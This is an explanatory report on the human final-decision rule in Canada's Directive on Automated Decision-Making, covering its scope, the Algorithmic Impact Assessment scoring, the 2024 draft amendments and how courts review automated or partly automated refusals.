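# The human final-decision rule in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

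## Federal decisions, the Treasury Board and the Directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive) sets rules for federal departments that use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. The Treasury Board, a committee of federal cabinet ministers, issued it in 2019. Before a department starts using such a system, it must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which places the system on a four-level scale. At the two upper levels, a human must make the final decision.

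*Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025) lists federal uses of AI, from detecting marine mammals in satellite images to triaging immigration applications. The Directive applies to only some of them, and a concept from administrative law determines which.

### A refused visa

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that an authorized official makes under a power from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The prerogative is the Crown's remaining authority to act without a statute, and Canada issues passports under it. An officer at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, makes an administrative decision when refusing a visitor visa to someone in Manila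 because the officer is not satisfied that the applicant will go home after the visit. Nobody abroad has a right to a visitor visa, but the definition also covers privileges and interests.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives other examples, such as appointing someone to a public service job, authorizing a drug for sale, or opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The people affected need not be Canadian or live in Canada. A decision about how much to spend on visa offices does not count, because it does not directly affect any one applicant's rights or interests.

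The officer's authority comes from the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, under which the immigration minister designates officers and specifies their powers. A foreign national who needs a visa must apply to an officer before coming to Canada, and the officer may issue one if satisfied, after an examination, that the person is not inadmissible and meets the Act's requirements. Regulations detail those requirements, including that a visitor will leave by the end of her authorized stay. Because the decision depends on whether the officer is satisfied, anything that shapes the officer's view of the file can affect the outcome.

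Another section of the same immigration Act lets an officer use an electronic system, including an automated one, to make a decision, provided the minister has made the system available. So the Act permits automated decisions in general terms, and the requirement that a human make the final decision comes from the Directive.

The Directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. The system need not involve AI; a set of rules that experienced officers wrote down can qualify. Partial automation means using such a system to inform, score, sort or recommend while an officer decides. If software had sorted the Manila application by its own measure of complexity, or shown the officer a summary of it, the refusal would have been partly automated even if the officer wrote all of the reasons.

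The impact levels reflect how much harm or disruption a decision could cause. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* defines Level I as little to no impact, Level II as moderate, Level III as high and Level IV as very high.

### What a Treasury Board directive is

The Treasury Board is the government's management board. It sets rules on how all departments spend money, manage staff and handle information, while individual ministers run areas such as immigration or fisheries. The Financial Administration Act gives the Board this power by letting it act for the cabinet on general administrative policy across the federal public service. Its permanent staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), maintains the Directive and oversees departments' compliance.

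Departments must follow a directive, whereas a guideline only advises them. Macdonald, who directs the responsible data and AI team at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), calls this one a "mandatory policy instrument". TBS's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* classes it more exactly as an "administrative policy". It is not legislation. Parliament never voted on it, and the government can rewrite it without Parliament's approval. The Board has delegated the power to issue, amend and rescind the companion Directive on Service and Digital to its president alone (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025).

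The text that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published in 2023 sets out consequences for institutions and individual public servants when a department breaches the Directive. These can include any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board thinks appropriate. Nothing in the text cancels a decision that a department made in breach. Departments must give clients any applicable recourse that is "available to them", but this requirement refers to recourse that exists elsewhere in law and does not create any new recourse.

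A department can also ask for an exception. Under the Government of Canada guide, it writes a rationale, gets approval from two of its own senior officials, and emails the request to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board. Officials could not ordinarily avoid a statutory duty this way.

Canadian courts have long drawn a similar line between internal policy and law. In *Martineau and Butters*, a prison case from 1977, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the penitentiary commissioner's directives on inmate discipline were instructions to staff and did not have the force of law. Internal policy can still carry some legal weight. In *Baker* (1999), the same court reviewed an immigration refusal and treated the minister's published guidelines as a useful indicator of a reasonable use of the power. An applicant may therefore be able to cite a policy when challenging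 a decision, even if she could not bring a case on the policy alone.

### Reviews and amendments, 2019 to 2025

The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply. It applies to systems they developed or procured after that date. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) still provided for an automatic review every six months, but the interval is now two years.

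The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation slides, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), summarize the Directive's four reviews. The first, in 2020–21, strengthened the requirements on transparency and quality assurance. The second, a year later, produced guidance on interpreting the Directive.

The third review, in 2022–23, extended the directive to decisions about federal employees, where before it had covered only services to the public outside government. It also required departments to assess their reasons for automating and the effects on persons with disabilities. The amendments took effect on 25 April 2023, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) gave departments until 25 October 2023 to apply the new measures to new systems and until 25 April 2024 to apply them to existing ones.

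The fourth review began in the summer of 2024. Staff at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the Directive, and that the department send it to TBS before the system goes live. They wanted departments to record when humans override a system and use those records to find and correct faults. Other proposals would have ended the exemption for Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General, and dropped the duty to release source code.

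The review was complete by October 2025, and Macdonald dates publication of the updates to June 2025. At least one proposed change was adopted. The 2024 slides proposed a duty to approve an assessment when updating it, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 AIA guidance cites that duty as part of the Directive. The consultation proposals alone do not show what else the final text contains. The June 2025 amendments are the latest known.

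### No general AI statute

Canada has no general AI statute. The government tried to pass one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022. The Act would have put obligations on organizations that design or deploy "high-impact" AI systems. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, the date given by the law firm Gowling WLG. *Evolving AI Regulation in Canada* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) instead dates its death to the dissolution before that year's election, after which the House of Commons could no longer revive the bill in a new session.

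The loss made little difference to the woman in Manila, because the Act would not have applied to federal government institutions. The Directive would have continued to govern IRCC's systems either way.

Bill C-36, the privacy bill that followed, deliberately omits AI regulation, as Arnold and colleagues note. It does address automated decisions in one respect, since an organization would have to explain, on request, an automated prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. But the bill replaces privacy rules for the private sector, so a visa applicant could not use it against a government department. It had its first reading on 15 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026). It was still pending in mid-September, when Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament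 returns*, described the session that would decide whether it passed.

Other federal proposals from 2026 deal with particular products. Bill C-34 would ban social media accounts for under-16s. In November, Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that a House committee was about to start hearings on it. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* describes measures to reduce harmful output from chatbots. Neither proposal would regulate how a department decides a visa application.

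### How a court reviews a refusal

A refused applicant's main route to a judge is judicial review in the Federal Court. The judge decides whether the officer's decision was reasonable and reached by a fair procedure, not whether the applicant should have the visa. In immigration cases, the applicant first needs the court's permission, known as leave. She has 60 days to apply for it if the matter arose outside Canada, and 15 days if it arose inside.

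The leading case on reasonableness is *Vavilov*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false identities. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, reasoning that he fell under an exception for children of foreign government employees. The Court found that reading of the law unreasonable.

Under *Vavilov*, the judge begins with the official's reasons and reads them in light of the file. The reasoning must be coherent, and the result must be one that the facts and the law can support. The person challenging the decision bears the burden, and the judge generally does not reweigh the evidence. A visa officer's reasons can be short, but they must address what matters in the file, and the more a decision affects someone's life, the more the reasons must reflect those stakes. If an officer writes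 that an applicant has weak family ties at home when the file shows a husband and three children there, the applicant has grounds to challenge the refusal.

Procedural fairness is a separate ground, and *Baker* is its starting point. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen with four Canadian-born children, had lived and worked in Canada for years without status when she asked to apply for permanent residence from inside the country on humanitarian and compassionate grounds. Immigration officials refused. The Supreme Court held that the amount of procedure a person is owed depends on the nature of the decision, the statutory scheme, the importance of the decision to the person, the person's legitimate expectations and the agency's own choice of procedure. Visitor visa applicants are owed an amount near the low end of the range. They do not usually get an interview, but an officer who doubts their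 honesty or relies on outside information they could not have anticipated should normally give them a chance to respond.

Part of *Baker* is relevant to partial automation. A senior officer relied on a junior officer's notes in refusing the request, and those notes gave a reasonable observer grounds to suspect bias. The Court set the refusal aside, holding that the duty of impartiality applied to every officer who played a significant role in the decision, including a subordinate who only reviewed the file. The Court was discussing people, so *Baker* leaves open whether the same reasoning extends to a program that summarizes the file.

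In a judicial review, the judge works from a record that generally contains only the material the officer had, the officer's reasons and the officer's file notes. The judge can admit new evidence as an exception, for instance to prove a procedural flaw that the file does not reveal. If a software tool produced a score or summary that nobody kept, the record may not show it, and the applicant has to learn of it some other way before she can complain about it.

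When an applicant wins, the judge usually sets the refusal aside and sends the application back for a different officer to decide, as the Supreme Court did in Baker's case. Courts seldom dictate the result, and do so mainly where only one outcome is possible. The wedding may well be over by the time the second officer decides, and that officer can lawfully refuse the visa again with better reasons.

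## What the final-decision rule requires

The final-decision rule is one row of the table in Appendix C of the Directive. The table has a row for each safeguard and a column for each impact level. A department's score on the AIA questionnaire determines its level and therefore which column applies. Under the body of the Directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior official who runs one branch of a department, must make sure that the system "allows for human intervention, when appropriate", as the table prescribes.

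### The row in April 2023

The text that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published in April 2023 allows a system to decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, the lower two of the four levels. At Levels III and IV, the process must include "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human." The rule makes no exception for favourable decisions, so a person must make the final decision at these levels even when it is an approval.

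An intervention point is presumably a place in the process where someone can act on the file, such as a screen where an officer confirms an applicant's identity before the software scores the claim. A process could have several of these and still end with the software issuing a refusal, but the requirement that a human make the final decision prevents this. It is unclear whether an officer who first sees the file at the end satisfies both conditions. The plural "points" suggests some earlier involvement, but the Directive defines neither an intervention point nor a final decision.

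At the lower levels, the row allows decisions without direct human involvement and imposes no duty. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance workload tool, a Level I system under the 2023 table, allows such decisions and lists "None" for peer review, notice to clients and analysis of effects on different groups.

The Directive is administrative policy, so it cannot permit software to make a decision that a statute reserves for a person. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage of a project, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance on the AIA lists checking the program's legal authority as one reason.

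The Government of Canada notice announcing the 2023 amendments lists seven changes, none of which concerns the human role in decisions.

### The November 2024 draft

During the fourth review, TBS proposed rewriting the row. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the draft beside the published text. The two versions of the row are below.

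| Impact level | April 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement. | The system may make decisions and assessments without direct human involvement. People take part in quality assurance and can override its decisions. |
| III and IV | The process includes specific human intervention points. A human makes the final decision. | The process includes clearly defined human involvement. People review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override its decisions and assessments. A human makes the final decision. |

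At Levels I and II, the draft still does not require anyone to look at each file. Quality assurance checks the system as a whole, for example by sampling a hundred decisions a month, while an override changes the result for one person. In its consultation slides, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said the addition clarifies that people remain involved even when the system decides. The slides also included notifying people when the system produces undesirable outputs. The full draft omits this notification, although staff need to know about a bad decision to override it.

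The change at Levels III and IV is more substantial. The 2023 wording includes an officer in the process without stating her task. The draft gives her the task of checking the output for accuracy and appropriateness, but defines neither term. Accuracy presumably means that the system got the facts right, and appropriateness that the result suits the applicant's case.

The 2023 text already partly implies the override power, since an officer who could not depart from a recommendation would hardly be making the final decision. But the draft extends the power to assessments, so the officer could reject a score or classification as well as the recommendation that follows from it. The slides give no reasons for the Level III and IV changes.

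The advocacy group AIGS Canada wanted the amendments to go further. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) summarizes its call for stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group compared these safeguards to those in nuclear power and aviation.

### What the June 2025 text kept

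The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page on the fourth review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, gave a timetable of consultation until 8 January 2025, approvals that winter and publication in late spring. The amendments came out in June 2025, roughly on schedule, but the Board did not adopt the draft word for word.

The section numbers show that provisions were added, restored or reordered after the consultation draft. In October 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guidance on the AIA listed the duty to consult lawyers at subsection 6.3.12 of the amended Directive, but it was at 6.3.10 in the draft. The duty to analyze effects on different population groups moved from 6.3.7 to 6.3.8.

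According to the same guidance, the extent of human involvement still rises with the impact level. The guidance does not reproduce the row, so it is unclear whether the adopted version kept the sentences on review and override. Both the 2023 text and the 2024 draft require a human to make the final decision, and the adopted version very probably does too. The rest of the draft wording shows what TBS wanted departments to do in late 2024.

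### One Level III file from start to finish

Suppose a department uses software to read disability benefit applications and recommend approval or refusal to an officer, and the department's AIA puts the system at Level III. The Government of Canada scope guide lists such recommendations among the uses the Directive covers.

Under the 2023 text, the department must do one of two things before launching the system: consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Also before launch, the officers must complete their training, and the deputy head, the public servant who runs the department, must approve the system. This approval is given once and does not cover individual files. The training and approval requirements vary by level, and the draft would have changed both.

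| Impact level | Training, 2023 text | Training, 2024 draft | Approval to operate, 2023 text | Approval to operate, 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Role-based, at a high level | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Documentation on the system | Role-based, at a high level | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | Documentation and completed courses | Role-based, technical and recurring | Deputy head | Deputy head |
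| IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Same as Level III | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

In role-based training, a developer might learn to maintain the software while a benefits officer learns to use it and explain its output. The draft would have given everyone who works with a system some training, even at Level I. The 2023 text requires departments to be able to verify that staff at Level IV have completed their courses, but the draft omits this requirement.

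Neither version of the row mentions automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) separately includes a question about whether departments have undertaken training on that risk.

Under the 2023 text, a man with a back injury who applies should see a plain-language notice, through whichever channel he uses, that an automated system plays a part in the decision. The department must also publish documentation about the system on its website.

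The software reads his file, finds no doctor's prognosis, gives the application a low score and recommends refusal. The 2023 text requires the department to document the system's decisions. A score is strictly an assessment rather than a decision, so the draft adds "assessment" to make departments document both. TBS described this as a clarification, but it could matter a good deal in a later court case, because the judge works mainly from the department's record.

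The 2023 text requires the officer who opens the file to make the final decision. The draft also requires her to check the recommendation. When she does, she finds the prognosis on the fourth page of a scanned letter that the software failed to read, so she overrides the recommendation and approves the benefit.

Under the 2023 version, the department had to monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule but had no express duty to log overrides. The draft would also require it to record overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts. If forty other officers had overridden refusals because of unread scans, the log would help the department find the fault. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat slides list this proposal under protections for persons with disabilities, as a way to document system failures. The proposal would apply at all four levels because it is in the body of the draft rather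 than in Appendix C.

Suppose instead that the letter contains no prognosis and the officer refuses the benefit. At Level III the department must send the applicant a plain-language explanation with the refusal and tell him how to challenge the refusal, if he can. The draft would also require the explanation to describe the main factors behind the system's output, such as the weight it gave to certain facts, and "how the system output was used by human officers".

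For a refused applicant, that last item could be the most useful part of the draft. He would learn from a good explanation that the software flagged a missing prognosis, and that the officer read his doctor's letter and agreed. But the phrase refers to officers in general, so a department might try to meet it with a stock paragraph about how officers consider the system's recommendation along with the rest of the file. He would then learn nothing about what happened to his own application. The department would not have owed him this explanation if the officer had approved the benefit.

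### Who approves a Level II system

For Level II, the entry is "None" in the official 2023 text and the assistant deputy minister in the November 2024 draft.

Before June 2025, the draft had no force, so the official text determined who had to approve a system. Under the Directive, a Level II system needed no approval to operate, and a Level III system needed the deputy head's approval. Since June 2025, the assistant deputy minister has been the most likely approver at Level II, but the draft is not enough to establish this.

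The duty to approve an updated AIA, a questionnaire about a system's risks, is separate from approval to operate the system, though the two are easy to confuse and the same official may give both.

### How much review a file must get

Neither the 2023 row nor the draft sets a minimum time per file or lists what an officer must read. An officer with seven and a half hours has three minutes per file if she has 150 files, and 45 minutes if she has ten. She complies with the 2023 row in both cases, provided that the process has the required intervention points and she makes the final decision. She could also work entirely from a summary the software wrote, because the row does not require her to open the documents behind it.

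The Government of Canada's spring 2025 question list for the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) covers whether the audit trail captures every recommendation and identifies the authorized decision-maker, and whether the department has a process to log overrides. It does not cover how long officers spend on a file or which documents they consult. The answers count toward a score for how well the department manages risk, and answering no does not by itself prevent the department from launching the system.

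A department that kept all of these records could at least calculate how often its officers override the software. If they overrode 20 of 1,000 recommendations, the 2% rate might mean that the software is nearly always right, or that the officers seldom check. To find out which, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the 980 files where the officer accepted the recommendation, and neither version expressly requires that.

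Other rules put some pressure on officers not to rush. An officer's reasons must address what matters in the file to survive judicial review, and she will struggle to write such reasons about a letter she has not read. The draft's accuracy check would add pressure from within the Directive, because it would be hard to claim that an officer had verified a finding about a medical report she never opened, however the department defined "review".

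A checklist from the EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for European Union institutions, recommends that oversight become more formal and robust as the risk to people rises, supported by documentation, training and technical safeguards. Canada's row also ties human involvement to risk, but the requirement changes only once, between Levels II and III, so an officer reviewing a Level IV recommendation has the same duties under the row as one reviewing a Level III recommendation.

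### Signing off a recommendation

If the benefits officer's screen recommends refusal and she presses "Confirm" without reading further, it is not obvious that she made the decision.

The Government of Canada scope guide gives some reason to think that an officer who reviews a system's final decision has not made that decision herself. Its examples of partial automation include a system that makes the final decision, which an officer then reviews, and, listed separately, a system that makes an intermediate decision before an officer makes the final one. If reviewing a decision is therefore different from making it, a department that used the first arrangement for a Level III system would breach the final-decision rule even though a person looked at every file.

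The guide is limited evidence here because its list is meant to show which systems fall under the Directive. Both arrangements do, so the list did not need to mark where review ends and decision begins.

A workable test is what happens if the officer does nothing. If the refusal letter goes out anyway, the software made the decision and she only had a chance to stop it. If the file stays open until she acts, the decision is hers, at least in form. The 2023 wording supports this test, but it less clearly rules out careless confirmation, because a person can make a final decision carelessly.

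The draft would help on this point, since an officer who confirms without reading has not reviewed anything for accuracy. But it also creates a new uncertainty by having people at Levels III and IV review the "decisions or recommendations made by the system", although people are supposed to make the final decision at those levels. The most natural reading is that the system's decisions are intermediate. On the other reading, a human makes the system's decision final by reviewing it, and there is no longer a difference between the two arrangements in the scope guide.

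Regulators in the United Kingdom have faced a similar question, because UK data protection law has special provisions for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Under the regulator's updated guidance, as summarized by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, token oversight is not enough, and the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it.

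The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, illustrates the standard with a recruiter whose software ranks candidates by their interview answers. The recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whom to reject, which counts as meaningful involvement. The officer who only pressed "Confirm" would fail the same test. UK guidance does not bind a Canadian department, but it defines the human's part in a way that the 2023 row does not.

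### When an earlier step settles the outcome

A system can also decide a case before the officer reaches it. The scope guide treats software that makes one or more decisions in a series as partial automation, and the spring 2025 AIA questions classify intermediate decisions as support for an officer.

In the disability benefit example, the software might first determine whether the applicant's condition qualifies as a disability, and the officer might then decide whether to pay. If the program cannot pay anyone without a qualifying condition, the officer has to refuse whenever the software's finding is negative. The Directive does not specify whether the "final" decision is the officer's refusal, which comes last, or the software's finding, which determines the outcome.

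The requirement for intervention points is a partial answer. A department could put a point at the disability finding, where an officer's judgment would make a difference. But the 2023 text does not specify where the points must be, so the department could put them at the identity check instead. The draft's power to override assessments goes further, because the officer deciding on payment could reject the negative finding itself. To use that power, she would need to see the finding and know that the software had produced it.

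The problem is worse in hiring, because some people never reach the last step. The scope guide covers AI tools that screen résumés and pass the strongest candidates on to interviews. If the tool screens out a candidate, a person may never read her application. If the department had rated that tool at Level III, its managers could still argue that they comply, because a human chooses whom to appoint. The guide supports this argument by listing appointing someone to a job as an example of an administrative decision.

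The candidate has the better argument, though. The Directive defines an administrative decision by its effect on someone's rights, privileges or interests, and the screening was the step that affected her interests. For her, it was also the last step. On that reading, a human would have to confirm each rejection before it took effect. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft expressly adopts this reading, and a department with 5,000 applicants for one post would have an obvious reason to resist it.

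Sorting is harder still, because software that only assigns files to queues does not reject anyone. The scope guide covers triage when the system uses its own criteria to judge how complex an application is. An officer who decides every file in both queues meets the requirement for a human final decision, even if files in one queue get five minutes each and files in the other get an hour.

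## Which systems are covered and how their impact level is scored

A system comes under the final-decision rule only if the Directive covers it and its AIA score then places it at Level III or IV. The Government of Canada scope guide sets five conditions for coverage, and a system that fails any of them is outside the Directive:

1. A department that is subject to the Directive uses the system.
2. The department developed, procured or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020.
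3. It has a part in making an administrative decision.
4. It replaces or assists human judgment.
5. It is in production, meaning that its output affects real clients.

### Departments and other institutions

The first condition relies on the Financial Administration Act, which lists government institutions in its schedules. About 97 of these institutions count as departments for this purpose.

The Directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because the statute that created the agency excludes it. This exclusion probably affects more people than any other, since the agency assesses income tax for most adults in Canada and pays family benefits. If it used software to refuse one of those benefits, the Directive would not require an employee to make the final decision, however serious the result for the family. The Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment, is excluded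 for the same reason.

The Directive also does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces, because they do not meet the Act's definition of a department. National Defence, the civilian department that supports them, does meet it. A tool for screening job applicants would therefore need an AIA if National Defence used it to hire civilians, but presumably not if the Forces used it to choose recruits.

The 2023 text of the Directive, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), also exempts seven Agents of Parliament, including the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. The agents can opt in by signing an agreement with TBS, and so can agencies and Crown corporations. TBS had proposed ending the exemption, but it is unclear whether the June 2025 text did so.

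### Systems from before April 2020

A system that a department built or bought before April 2020 stays outside the Directive until someone significantly modifies it. Under the Government of Canada guide, a modification is significant if it changes what the system does, or who it is used on, in a way that could affect the decision. Upgrading the system's analysis and using it on a new group of clients or for another service both count. If one department gives its benefits software to another, the second department may have to treat the software as a new system.

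Security patches, routine maintenance and moving a system to the cloud without changing it do not require an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Retraining a model is harder to classify, because the guide exempts it only when it does not significantly affect how the system functions or analyzes files. Suppose a department retrains a fraud model on last year's files and the model begins to flag twice as many applicants. The department should complete an AIA because the model's effect on decisions has changed, even though the software looks the same to officers. A department that does not monitor the model's output might never notice the change.

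### Decisions and judgment

Because partial automation meets the third condition, a department cannot avoid the AIA by keeping an officer in charge of the final decision.

This was less obvious before 2023, when the Directive applied to systems used to "recommend or make" a decision. According to Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, the word "recommend" had led people to think that systems with a smaller role were not covered. The three worked on AI policy at TBS and were giving their team's position, not the government's. They wanted to cover any system that could influence the decision, including one that only recognizes text in a client's documents, and suggested replacing "recommend" with "support". The 2023 text instead covers systems that make a decision "or a related assessment about a client", which has much the same effect.

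Bitar and colleagues also explain that the Directive extends the principles that already govern human decision-makers, such as procedural fairness, to decisions that departments automate. Whether a system is covered depends less on its technology than on what the department uses it for, so an AI spam filter is outside the Directive.

Whether the Directive covers software that applies a short list of if-then rules depends on where the rules came from. If a program's regulations limit it to people aged 18 or over, software that applies this limit is not covered because it exercises no judgment. But if officers draw on their experience to write a rule that sends every applicant under 25 for extra checks, software that applies that rule is covered, although it is no more complicated, because the rule contains the officers' judgment.

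The guide's examples include several pairs of similar tasks on opposite sides of the line.

| Task | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications | By complexity, using criteria the machine defines | By age or province, using rules in legislation |
| Running a chatbot | Officers use it to recommend a course of action | It directs clients to government websites |
| Summarizing text | Client information, for an officer deciding eligibility | An unclassified news article, for colleagues |
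| Processing a form | Recommending approval or denial | Checking that the mandatory fields are filled in |
| Producing a number | The probability that a transaction is fraudulent | A cost, from published prices and formulas |

The directive also covers systems that match data from several sources and present the result to an officer, and facial recognition systems that select people for additional scrutiny. The examples about summaries and presenting information are relevant to Chinook, the IRCC software that condenses applicants' information for visa officers.

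The guide tells departments to ask their lawyers when they are unsure whether a decision is administrative. It also encourages them to follow the Directive voluntarily for AI systems outside its scope, such as those that support policy decisions.

### Pilots and tests

The last condition excludes experiments so that researchers can try something out without completing an AIA. A department can run software on sample data or in a sandbox without meeting the Directive's requirements. The Directive does apply to a pilot if its results contribute to decisions about clients, even a small number of them. For example, it applies if a department tries its disability benefit software on 200 real applications and officers see the recommendations. If the software scores the same files but nobody uses the scores, the system appears to remain outside the Directive.

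Departments still have to plan for compliance while they test a system they intend to use. The guide advises them to test the safeguards as well as the software.

### National security systems

The Directive's parent policy, the Policy on Service and Digital, excludes national security systems from the Directive. The category is broad, and its systems vary in risk and secrecy. TBS still advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to meet every requirement except those that could reasonably be expected to harm national security. For example, a department might keep the workings of a border-screening tool secret but still test it for bias. In some cases it could also publish the AIA, because the questionnaire avoids sensitive details.

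Under this advice, a department would struggle to justify dropping the final-decision rule by citing secrecy, since an officer can make a decision without disclosing anything. It might have a better argument where it needs a response faster than a person can give one. But the advice is not binding, and TBS says its approach to these systems is still evolving.

### Asking for an exception

Requests for an exception go to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025), the department's own architecture review board, if it has one, assesses the request first.

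The government-wide board mostly reviews the design of technology projects. Proposals go to the board if they involve emerging technologies or exceed a spending threshold of $2.5 million to $25 million, depending on the department. Many AI projects are therefore likely to come before it even if the department is not seeking an exception.

The scope guide gives no criteria for granting exceptions and does not require anyone to publish them. If a Level III system were exempt from the final-decision rule, an applicant might have no way to find out. It is also not entirely clear that the board decides on exceptions, because Bitar and colleagues list granting exemptions among the responsibilities of the Chief Information Officer of Canada, a senior TBS official.

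### How the AIA turns answers into a level

If the Directive covers a system, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page on the tool lists 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. The total for the risk questions is the raw impact score. An earlier version of the page listed 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46.

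| Risk area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total | Earlier maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, risk of exploitation | 10 | 22 | 13.0% | 27 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed and configured it | 9 | 17 | 10.1% | 0 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its output, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 8.9% | 6 |
| Decision | The kind of decision and line of business | 1 | 8 | 4.7% | 7 |
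| Impact | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment; reversibility | 20 | 52 | 30.8% | 42 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 16 | 55 | 32.5% | 44 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 100% | 126 |

The mitigation questions cover consultation, worth 10 points, and safeguards for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, worth 67 in total. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score to get the current score. Otherwise, the current score equals the raw score.

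The level depends on which of the bands below contains the current score divided by 169. The last column lists the whole-number scores clearly inside each band.

| Level | Percentage of maximum | Current score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25% | 0 to 42 |
| II | 26 to 50% | 44 to 84 |
| III | 51 to 75% | 87 to 126 |
| IV | 76 to 100% | 129 to 169 |

### How a Level III system becomes Level II

Suppose the disability benefit software has a raw impact score of 95. That is 56.2% of 169, so without the deduction the system is at Level III and an officer must make the final decision on every application.

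Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get any deduction. With 62, its current score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 47.8% of the maximum, which is Level II. The final-decision rule then no longer applies, and under the 2023 text the software could refuse applications without an officer, if the law governing the benefit allows it.

The deduction lowers every raw score from 87 to 99, roughly the lower third of Level III, to Level II. A raw score of 102 or more stays at Level III even with full marks for mitigation. The deduction can also move a system from Level IV to Level III, but the final-decision rule applies at both levels.

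There is a reasonable case for taking mitigation into account. A system that has been tested for bias and has a good audit trail and a working complaints process is less dangerous than the same system without them. The deduction also gives departments a reason to put these measures in place. But the TBS page does not explain the choice of 15% or 80%, and the all-or-nothing threshold is hard to defend, because the 62nd mitigation point can remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision, while the next 15 points do not increase the deduction.

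The measures that earn the deduction may also have little to do with the safeguard it removes. The questions in the Government of Canada's fall 2024 draft cover consultations, data quality, logs, privacy assessments and recourse, among other things. A department could earn none of the 10 points for consultation and still reach 62 from the remaining 67.

### Whether safeguards lower the level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page also contains a statement that seems to conflict with the deduction. Departments must implement the measures the Directive requires at their system's level, but doing so "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project." Only a new AIA with updated information can change that level.

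The statement and the deduction can be reconciled because the tool applies the deduction when it assigns a level, and the statement concerns what happens afterwards. A department whose system has been assigned Level III cannot lower it to Level II by training its officers and commissioning a peer review.

TBS tells every department to complete two AIAs. The first is due at the start of the design phase. The second is due before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the department built, and the department publishes it as the final result. If the benefits team had 50 mitigation points at the design stage and 62 by launch, its published assessment would put the system at Level II.

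Some of the added points could come from measures the Directive requires anyway. The 2023 text requires a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for studying effects on different groups of people, from Level II upward. One question in the 2024 draft questionnaire is whether the department has done such an analysis of its data, and the answer counts under mitigation. Another is whether the team has consulted legal services, which is compulsory at every level. So safeguards do not lower the level directly, but some can help to lower it when the department next completes the questionnaire.

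The draft questions come in two tenses, one for projects in design and one for projects close to launch. A team still designing its system can answer yes to "Will you" questions about work it has only planned. The second AIA should reveal any plans the team did not carry out.

### When the department does not know the answer

TBS tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is not sure it has. But it is not cautious for risk questions, because an unknown risk gets the same score as the smallest one.

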